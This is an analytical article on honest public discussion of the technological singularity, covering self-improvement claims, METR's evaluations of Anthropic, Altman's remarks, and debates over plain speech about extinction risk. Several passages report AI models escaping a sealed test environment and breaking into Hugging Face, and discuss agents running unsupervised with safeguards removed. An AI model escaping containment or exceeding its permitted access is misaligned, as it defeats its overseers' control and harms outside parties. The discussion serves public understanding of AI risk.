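# Norms for honest, evidence-based public discussion of the technological singularity and transformative AI

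## What the discussion is about and how statements in it can mislead

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades. In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to announce that it had arrived or was about to, and academics and journalists answered that it had not. People in this debate also disagree about how anyone should talk about machines in public, including how sure a speaker must be before raising an alarm, whether it is fair to use frightening words if they are effective, and what a company owes to people outside it. People who propose norms for honest, evidence-based discussion are trying to settle this second disagreement, or at least to stop it from getting in the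 way of the debate about the machines themselves.

### The terms

The modern idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

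The last step doesn't follow from Good's definition alone. The idea, as Harris explains in a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is that one round of self-improvement leaves a system better equipped for the next. Suppose the first round brings a gain *g* and every later round brings *r* times the gain before it, where *r* is fixed. If *r* is below 1, the total improvement never passes *g*/(1 − *r*), no matter how many rounds follow. An explosion requires gains that hold steady or grow, and whether they do is an empirical question.

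*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made "singularity" the usual name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had already used the word, apparently for ordinary technical progress. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said it would be surprising if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

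People now use "singularity", often loosely, for any of four claims. Recursive self-improvement means AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. Showing this requires measurements from inside AI companies of how much AI speeds up research and whether each generation of models speeds it up further. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so the evidence must cover a very wide range of tasks, including those machines do badly. One brilliant mathematical proof is not enough. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The evidence for it is in measures such as output, jobs and health, and the change could come from many systems, none of them smarter than a good engineer. The singularity in the strict sense also involves people losing the ability to predict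 or control what happens.

Any of the first three could happen without the fourth. Self-improvement could also stall well short of superintelligence. So a person can dispute one claim and accept another without contradiction. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, made the sceptic's case on recursive self-improvement. Two months later Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, instead doubted that arguments about AI safety should centre on such an event at all.

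### How statements mislead

Lying means saying something one believes to be false so that others will believe it. Outsiders can rarely identify a lie because they rarely know what the speaker believed. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from misleading statements that are true, or at least not false.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a good example in August 2026. In a public risk report, it said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from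 one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence could mislead without anyone at Anthropic having lied. The company's best guess was under two, and it said so, but someone who had only that sentence could just as easily have pictured 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

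The wording misled by what it suggested and by what it left out. Omission alone is harder to judge, since every statement leaves out nearly everything. A workable test is whether the missing fact would have changed a reasonable listener's conclusion. AP (2026) summarized METR's later findings by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and a reader who knew that might well draw a different conclusion.

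The figure of 1.97 can also mislead, because its two decimal places suggest a much finer measurement than anyone has made. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR said of its own later estimate, "around twice", that it would not be surprised by something nearer 1.3 or 3. Repeating the decimals without the range is false precision.

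Vague words can also mislead, and speakers tend not to notice them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. Speakers left about 40% of the definitions unstated, compared with 9% of the factual claims. The interviews come from one podcast, and the models had to infer what people left unsaid, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future), optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, so clearer definitions would let listeners see what the disagreement is about but would not end it.

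Another fault is false balance, or giving equal time to unequal cases. If a broadcaster seats a person who denies that AI writes working software opposite a person who has measured it, viewers will think the question is open when it isn't. Koçak and colleagues' finding that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts also suggests that false balance is mainly a danger when the question is what AI does now, and that equal time for forecasts, such as predictions about 2035, will often be fair.

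The virtues people ask for in place of these faults are also easy to confuse. Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is being right. Candour is volunteering what one believes about a serious matter, which requires more than not lying. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so claims made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time.

Honesty, accuracy, candour and calibration are mostly separable, as five hypothetical engineers at an AI company illustrate. The first expects the company's next model to break out of its test environment and says so when a reporter asks. If the model doesn't break out, the engineer was honest but wrong. The second expects no breakout but predicts one for the attention, and if it happens, the prediction was accurate but dishonest. The third answers every question truthfully but never raises the worry unasked,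 and so is honest without being candid. The fourth volunteers every fear at 90% and sees only one in ten come true, which is candour without calibration. The fifth privately puts most such risks at 95% but always repeats the 70% given by a forecaster with an excellent record, so the stated numbers are well calibrated but the engineer doesn't believe them. Candour does require honesty, at least on the matter in question, because nobody can volunteer a belief they don't hold.

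### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

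One can take the remark in at least four ways.

1. Altman meant what Vinge meant. Then the remark is true only if greater-than-human intelligence already drives progress and people have lost the power to predict or control it. They had not. OpenAI could still shut the models down after the break-in, as the analyst Brian Jackson pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Altman's later words don't fit this reading either. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", and asked for limits on AI so that people could go on making good predictions about the future. The eve comes before the day.

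2. AI can now improve itself. This is how ABC News took it. In a weak version, AI does a good part of the work of building the next AI and noticeably speeds it up. In a strong version, AI does that work without people and each generation quickens the next. These need quite different evidence.

3. The singularity is gradual and has been under way for some time. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, had written that it "happens bit by bit" and described AI's help with research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". On this reading the remark is true if AI keeps getting better and people keep getting used to it. That is very likely, and it is also the trouble: as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, each new capability could then count as another sign. The same essay already placed humanity "past the event horizon", so it is unclear what had newly happened by July 2026.

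4. Altman was expressing amazement. The "like" and the lunch table point this way. The remark is then true if he was amazed, and nobody else can learn much from it.

A listener can't tell which of these is meant, and a speaker challenged on the first can retreat to the third, deliberately or not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also told an International Monetary Fund audience on 17 October that "the singularity is here", but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defined the word as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. Clark supported the claim with examples, including AI's part in solving old mathematical problems and largely AI-designed drugs in trials. The definition and examples give readers something specific to dispute. They can object, for instance, that a list of achievements doesn't measure the pace of science as a whole.

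Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They answered no, which is right on the first reading, though their reasons are less secure than their conclusion.

They begin by stating that the term "has a precise meaning", taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself too fast for people to predict or control. Vinge's own usage was less precise. The 1993 paper lists four routes to the singularity, including computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. At one point Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and at another he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". Altman uses the term more loosely still, but it was already imprecise in Vinge's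 paper.

The technical argument is that a language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Riemer and Peter grant that models help by producing training data and writing code, but reply that all of this still happens within a loop that humans initiate. Both descriptions are correct, but neither rules out recursive self-improvement. Good's machine designs a better successor rather than rewriting itself, and the fact that a person starts a training run is weak evidence about who did the work that made the new model better.

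Newer evidence comes from METR staff, who spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI can evidently contribute a lot even when humans initiate the loops. The weak version of the second reading therefore looks probably true, at least at this one company by autumn 2026.

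The evidence doesn't support the strong version of the claim. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even a doubling of speed would not amount to a runaway process. METR's figures are compatible with the view of Szczerba, a commentator in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, who allowed that a gentler singularity may have begun but saw "no evidence" of a cycle beyond human control. Lorica adds, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would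 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". They argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to deny that the models of July were superintelligent, but not to think superintelligence incoherent. Even if there are many scales, a machine might still rank above people on all of them, which is what Good's definition requires. Self-improvement requires less, since AI would only have to be good at AI research.

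Their remaining complaint is that describing an agent as "going rogue" shifts blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology. That seems fair as a point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how capable the models were, since a company can be careless with a very capable system.

### Who speaks, and the four positions

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most obvious stake in the discussion. Talk of enormously powerful AI arriving soon attracts investors, recruits and customers, though it may also attract regulators. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and says his essay aims to persuade as well as inform. Clark admits to both describing what is happening in AI and helping to cause it. Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from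 Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

Critics have interests too. Academics gain readers by disputing a famous man's claims, and some also have a more specific interest. Riemer and Peter, for example, direct Sydney Executive Plus, a University of Sydney programme for business leaders, and their article ends by asking for education "most of all". Campaigners find it easier to raise money and attract attention when danger looks close, but they lose credibility when they predict a disaster by a certain date and it doesn't happen. Journalists want an audience and need their sources to keep talking to them. Officials risk blame for ignoring a real danger and for acting on a false one. Knowing a speaker's interests helps a listener decide which mistakes to look for, though having an interest doesn't make a claim false.

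Four positions on how all these people should speak have emerged.

1. People who believe that AI gravely endangers humanity should say so outright, because the public cannot respond to a danger that those who know most about it play down.
2. Speakers answer for what their words do, so among the true things they could say they should choose those that help an audience understand and act well.
3. Nobody should claim more than the evidence shows, however high the stakes, since trust lost on an exaggeration is not there when a sound warning comes.
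4. Talk of superintelligence is itself the distortion: O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees technology's "prophets" presenting it as inevitable and themselves as the only safeguard, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed.

Much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about how far anyone can trust predictions about AI, including those of the people who build it, and about how warnings, admissions of uncertainty and corrections affect the people who hear them. They also disagree about whether anyone can make companies speak truthfully when the companies hold most of the evidence, and whether public discussion changes how companies and governments develop AI.

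## The case for saying plainly what one believes about the danger

Many people who work on AI policy think advanced AI could kill everyone, yet raise milder concerns when they meet politicians. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) urged them to say what they believe "loudly and often". He had just finished a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the essay also asks readers to pre-order it.

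Soares uses "courage" to mean plainly naming the problem one is actually worried about. This doesn't require rudeness. An adviser can state this worry to a senator, add that the senator needn't agree, offer to go through the reasons another day, and cooperate on other things in the meantime. But an adviser who mainly fears superintelligence and warns only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons is not being courageous in this sense. A developer is courageous if it says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and admits that it is racing anyway because it believes the next company would do it worse. Soares thinks that statement is courageous, even though the racing itself may be a bit cowardly.

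### Why plain speech might work

Soares argues that listeners notice how a speaker feels about what they are saying. Someone who mentions extinction with visible embarrassment teaches listeners that the belief is embarrassing, while someone who treats it as a serious and fairly obvious threat makes them more likely to do the same. Soares adds that speakers need not act as if they were alone, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the field's most cited researchers have voiced the same fear.

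On this account, softened claims also sound evasive. The example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. They put forward a mild bill, which the legislature weakened further and the governor vetoed. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance still described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to big technology firms. They had not understood that anyone was worried about extinction. Soares doesn't blame them, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for an annual report.

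One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode can't settle the matter. One would expect a veto whether the bill was too bold or too timid, so the veto doesn't favour either explanation.

The argument's last claim is that officials are more willing to hear about the danger than advocates expect. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, after some encouragement to speak their minds, suggested only that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

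Soares's main evidence is the book's reception. The authors asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People the authors could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly responded warmly. Soares also reports that cold emails to celebrities got few answers, and that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private.

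These experiences are weak evidence. The official at the dinner already feared superintelligence before anyone spoke plainly, so the story suggests that the guests' caution was unnecessary with this person, not that plain speech changes minds. Outsiders also can't check the story, because Soares isn't free to give the details. Five endorsements out of seven is a small sample. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from security professionals, which they weren't, the result would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 30% to 96%. People can also praise a book as important without agreeing with its title. And nobody sent a softened version of the book to a similar group, so there is nothing to compare the response with.

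The endorsements suggest that some advocates had underestimated how many respectable people would publicly support a blunt message. The SB 1047 drafter, who had reason to defend the cautious approach, told Soares that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of what was acceptable in Washington, but added that courage working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

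### What people can't do while they hide a shared belief

While Soares focuses on how plain speech affects a listener, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) focuses on how silence affects people who already agree. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wanted a halt to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. They kept meeting people who said they wanted a halt too but thought it infeasible. These people argued for something more modest and kept quiet about their real view so that others would take the modest proposal seriously.

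Leahy and Alfour object that this caution helps make the halt infeasible. At the time, many people in AI safety were publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards or pause when their models reach certain levels of ability. Leahy and Alfour write that, as a result, people repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most of the field was content for AI companies to carry on. On this view, advocates who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can safely hold in politics at a given time, help keep it narrow.

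The argument depends on the difference between what everyone knows and what is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on a project that each of them privately wants to stop. If all three sign a letter, the project stops, which is worth 10 to each of them. If only one or two sign, the project continues and each signer loses 5. If *p* is the probability that both of the others sign, Ana gains on average by signing only if 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 1/3.

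Ana initially gives each colleague an independent 50% chance of agreeing with her. The chance that both will sign is then at most 1/4, so she keeps quiet. Ben and Chloe reason the same way, and a project that nobody wants carries on. If a friend then tells each of them, separately and in confidence, that the other two want to stop, all three know that everyone agrees, but Ana doesn't know that anyone has told Ben. If he still puts the chance at 1/4, he won't sign, and she would lose 5 by signing. The doubt goes away only if they all say what they think in the same room, where each can see the others hear it. Signing then makes sense for each of them as long as they expect the others to sign too. Common knowledge makes that expectation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

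Private agreement doesn't satisfy Leahy and Alfour, who say many company leaders will admit behind closed doors that AGI progress would stop in a saner world. They imagined a chain of public statements, starting with two influential organisations, the research group ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy. Both would say that progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Safety staff at the AI companies would then say the same, followed by any company leaders who agreed, and after that they could all plan together openly.

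The essay also maintains that hiding one's beliefs, in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false, is lying, which stretches the word. One reader, who had talked to a number of people in AI policy, replied that an advocate who warns about AI-designed bioweapons usually does fear them, and that leaving out a greater fear of AI takeover is ordinary politics. It would become a lie if the advocate were asked directly about takeover and implied less risk than they believed in. The distinction seems right, but the silence can still mislead in a way that matters, since a legislator who learned that a witness's main fear was AI takeover might well want a different law.

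Another reader denied that the supposedly hidden belief was shared at all, and gave rough personal estimates. This reader put the chance of catastrophe at 35%. An American pause on training larger models, imposed by executive order in 2024, would lower it to 25%. A good regulator enforcing something like the scaling policies would lower it to 5%, and a strong international pause of ten years or more to 3%. Someone with these estimates is very frightened of AI and still prefers regulation to a national pause, without concealing anything. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had spoken up, they might likewise have found that Ben wanted an inspector and Chloe a six-month delay, which would be useful to know but wouldn't produce a letter all three could sign.

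### The September 2026 resignation

Three years later, a researcher publicly described a similar gap between private and public talk. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

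Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had internalized them, but were trying to get to superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

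Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, while he heard the same people "express fear privately".

He claimed less than many people took from the thread, and he gave no probability of his own. He called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

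Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

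Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also responded, writing in a personal capacity. Marks said that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said they kept going because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. Existing methods could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but not align them robustly, and the plan, so far as one existed, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

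Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He did not adopt Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on making models more capable. His statement could still count as courageous by Soares's standard, which applies to what people say and not to what they go on building.

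Readers could easily mistake what Hubinger had endorsed. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. The summary attached to paddo's post gives the estimate as "over 10% this decade", although the post quotes Hubinger correctly. "More than 10%" also has no upper limit, and the number is one person's degree of belief, not a measured frequency.

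Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier resignations drew far fewer. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril" and got about a million. Those warnings were blunt too, so bluntness can't explain why Coxon's got 28 times as many views as Leike's.

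paddo credits the replies from people still working at the companies, and borrows the term "preference cascade" for them: people reveal a view they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. This is close to what Leahy and Alfour hoped for, although more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow development deliberately. Hubinger added a name, a number and an admission about the missing plan. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres, and OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also warns that a belief can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, whether it is true or false. Senator Cruz, whom Soares had quoted arguing against regulation, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Soares would have expected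 that, but the break-ins of the summer may have done as much to frighten the senator as anyone's choice of words.

### The demand for evidence

Several journalists thought Coxon had told the public too little. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he offered no emails, no screenshots and no example of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since everything he had revealed about their practices was already public. Forlini also complained that Coxon proposed no legislation. That is a little unfair, because he raised the possibility of a temporary ban, as *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) notes.

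How fair the wider demand is depends on which of Coxon's claims it concerns. One claim was about what people in the industry believe, and testimony is the right kind of evidence for that. Hubinger and Marks gave such testimony about Anthropic, or at least about themselves and the colleagues they know, but "the people building AI" is a much larger group. The closest thing to a count is a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. People with those estimates believe that AI could kill everyone, but the figures don't show that they think it could happen by 2030.

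Coxon had seen no safety compromises of this kind at Anthropic, so his charge of irresponsibility was against the race itself. Leaked emails wouldn't prove or disprove that charge, though they would matter a great deal if he had claimed that managers overruled a particular warning.

Listeners who are told that AI could cause extinction need to know how, and the critics had good reason to press this point. The thread mentions superhuman systems hacking and acquiring power, with little explanation of how one step leads to the next. Marks argued more fully that if developers can't reliably control what their systems aim at, and the systems have already broken out of tests and into real companies without anyone asking them to, then more capable systems might do much worse. The break-ins are good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of current models. They don't show how likely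 that is to end in extinction, and neither Marks nor Hubinger explained how to get from the break-ins to a figure like 10%.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a narrower danger. In Newport's account, an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next, does it and reports the result. Newport thinks the hazard comes from agents that have hacking tools, models with their safeguards removed, few restrictions, and days to run unsupervised. Newport doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but expects them to do serious damage and wants companies to stop making them more powerful. A regulator could act on that description more easily than on Coxon's.

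Newport's article also shows a risk of speaking plainly. Newport quotes Marks's opening point, about extinction, and concludes that Anthropic's employees had declared "no interest in stopping", although Marks wrote four points later that many of them were desperate to slow down.

### Sincerity, confidence and who speaks

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Agreement among his former colleagues is also weaker support than it looks. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *‘Gambling with our lives’: Another AI employee quits over safety concerns* that people who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic. That history probably attracts people who are already worried, so agreement among twenty of its researchers about the danger is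 weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent observers. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that they are more concerned because they know more, or that the most worried people joined first.

An advocate of plain speech can accept all this and still argue that nobody can examine a belief until someone states it. Once Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, outsiders could ask the company what it would do without one.

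Confidence is a more awkward problem for Soares because it is part of his argument. If listeners take a belief more seriously when the speaker seems unashamed of it, they will do so whether or not the belief is true. One commenter on the essay agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and feel less free to ask for reasons. The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which are harder, such as "the AI might want to take our stuff".

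Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't, and that the advice is compatible with introducing a belief with "my best understanding of the evidence is". Another reader noticed that Soares's examples of courageous statements are nearly all in the first person, which leaves the listener free to disagree. Soares also suggested asking sceptics what they know that the Nobel laureates don't. This is harder to defend, because it replaces reasons with a list of names. Writing "I personally think", as Hubinger did, at least marks a claim as a judgement, but it would help more to add what the judgement is based on and what would change it.

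The public can get a false picture even if every speaker is sincere and careful, because the most alarmed people have the strongest reason to speak. If 20 of 100 researchers put the risk of extinction at 50% and the other 80 put it at 2%, their average is 11.6%. But if half of the alarmed group speaks in public and only one in twenty of the others does, the audience hears ten honest estimates of 50% and four of 2%, which average about 36%.

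The natural reply is that people with moderate and low estimates should be just as candid. A commenter who disagrees with Soares on many points made a version of this reply, saying that the position people state without embarrassment could be that the threat is real and society should do more about it, rather than that everyone will die. By the same reasoning, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% should say so, even among colleagues who would think it complacent. If all 100 imaginary researchers gave their estimates, the audience would learn the true average and also that most of the researchers were not very worried.

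In practice, someone who expects a catastrophe has more reason to act on the duty to speak plainly, by resigning, writing a thread or giving interviews, than someone who puts the risk at 1%. If only alarmed people took Soares's advice to speak "loudly and often", their views would be even more overrepresented in public discussion. Journalists and legislators who want to know what AI researchers believe would therefore also have to ask those who haven't spoken publicly, about the same outcome and ten-year period as Hubinger's estimate.

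## The case for choosing words by their effects

Even people committed to speaking plainly have to decide what to say in a two-minute interview. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists like him had promised to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also wanted to prevent disastrous climate change. That took public support and therefore media coverage, which pushed them to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" and thought no formula could solve it. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant being both.

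Schneider had been complaining about soundbites, but people mostly repeated his complaint as a soundbite, and his critics usually left out the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue was printed, but Schneider thought even the corrected quotation was misleading without its context.

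The word "honest" makes the choice sound starker than it is. Schneider later explained that by "honest" he meant covering every caveat in depth, which nobody has time to do on air, and leaving out a caveat isn't lying. His remedies were metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and longer writings, from editorials to books, where curious readers could find the caveats. He also wanted scientists to warn audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values.

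If speakers can't avoid choosing what to say, they may as well choose with the listener in mind. A true sentence informs nobody if the audience misunderstands or ignores it, and a speaker who could have foreseen this bears some of the blame. People worried about AI have used this reasoning to defend three practices that each need a separate justification: waiting before raising an alarm, leading with some real risks rather than others, and withholding some true information.

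### When to raise the alarm

By mid-2023, prominent AI scientists and company heads had publicly warned of extinction, and governments had promised to look into it. One writer who shared the concern cautioned that this success might have come too soon. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. In that case, by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. People would mock the warnings, much as they had mocked *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached.

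The writer still wanted people to speak up, and advised them to say that nobody knows when such AI will exist, that it may well take more than a decade, and that the work has to start now because it will take a long time. One reader replied that AI would go on doing impressive things, so few people in 2033 would think the warnings foolish. The writer accepted this as a strong objection. But another reader expected years of useful and apparently harmless AI to make the public less willing to believe in the danger.

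Events so far have supported the first reader. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the warnings of 2023 are unlikely to look silly by 2028. Warnings with dates are more likely to. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. That statement won't be false if 2030 passes without disaster, but many people will remember it as a prediction.

Even a well-calibrated warning will usually look like a false alarm. If the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%, roughly the bottom of Hubinger's range, there is a 90% chance that the decade will pass without one. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be no survivors to recognize that the warning was justified. Speakers can limit the damage to their credibility by saying in advance that there will probably be no catastrophe, and that they are warning about the remaining 10% chance. Waiting for overwhelming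 evidence would protect their credibility better, but if AI improves very fast, that evidence could come too late to act on.

### Which danger to mention first

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI might cause extinction and want a public movement for regulation, but they argue that talking about extinction won't create one. They give three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes recursive self-improvement feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

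The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these effects in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, whose story about nuclear war moved the American public. They answer that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but one could find a similar explanation for almost any frightening message that worked.

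Their more direct evidence is a June 2025 opinion survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. About 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

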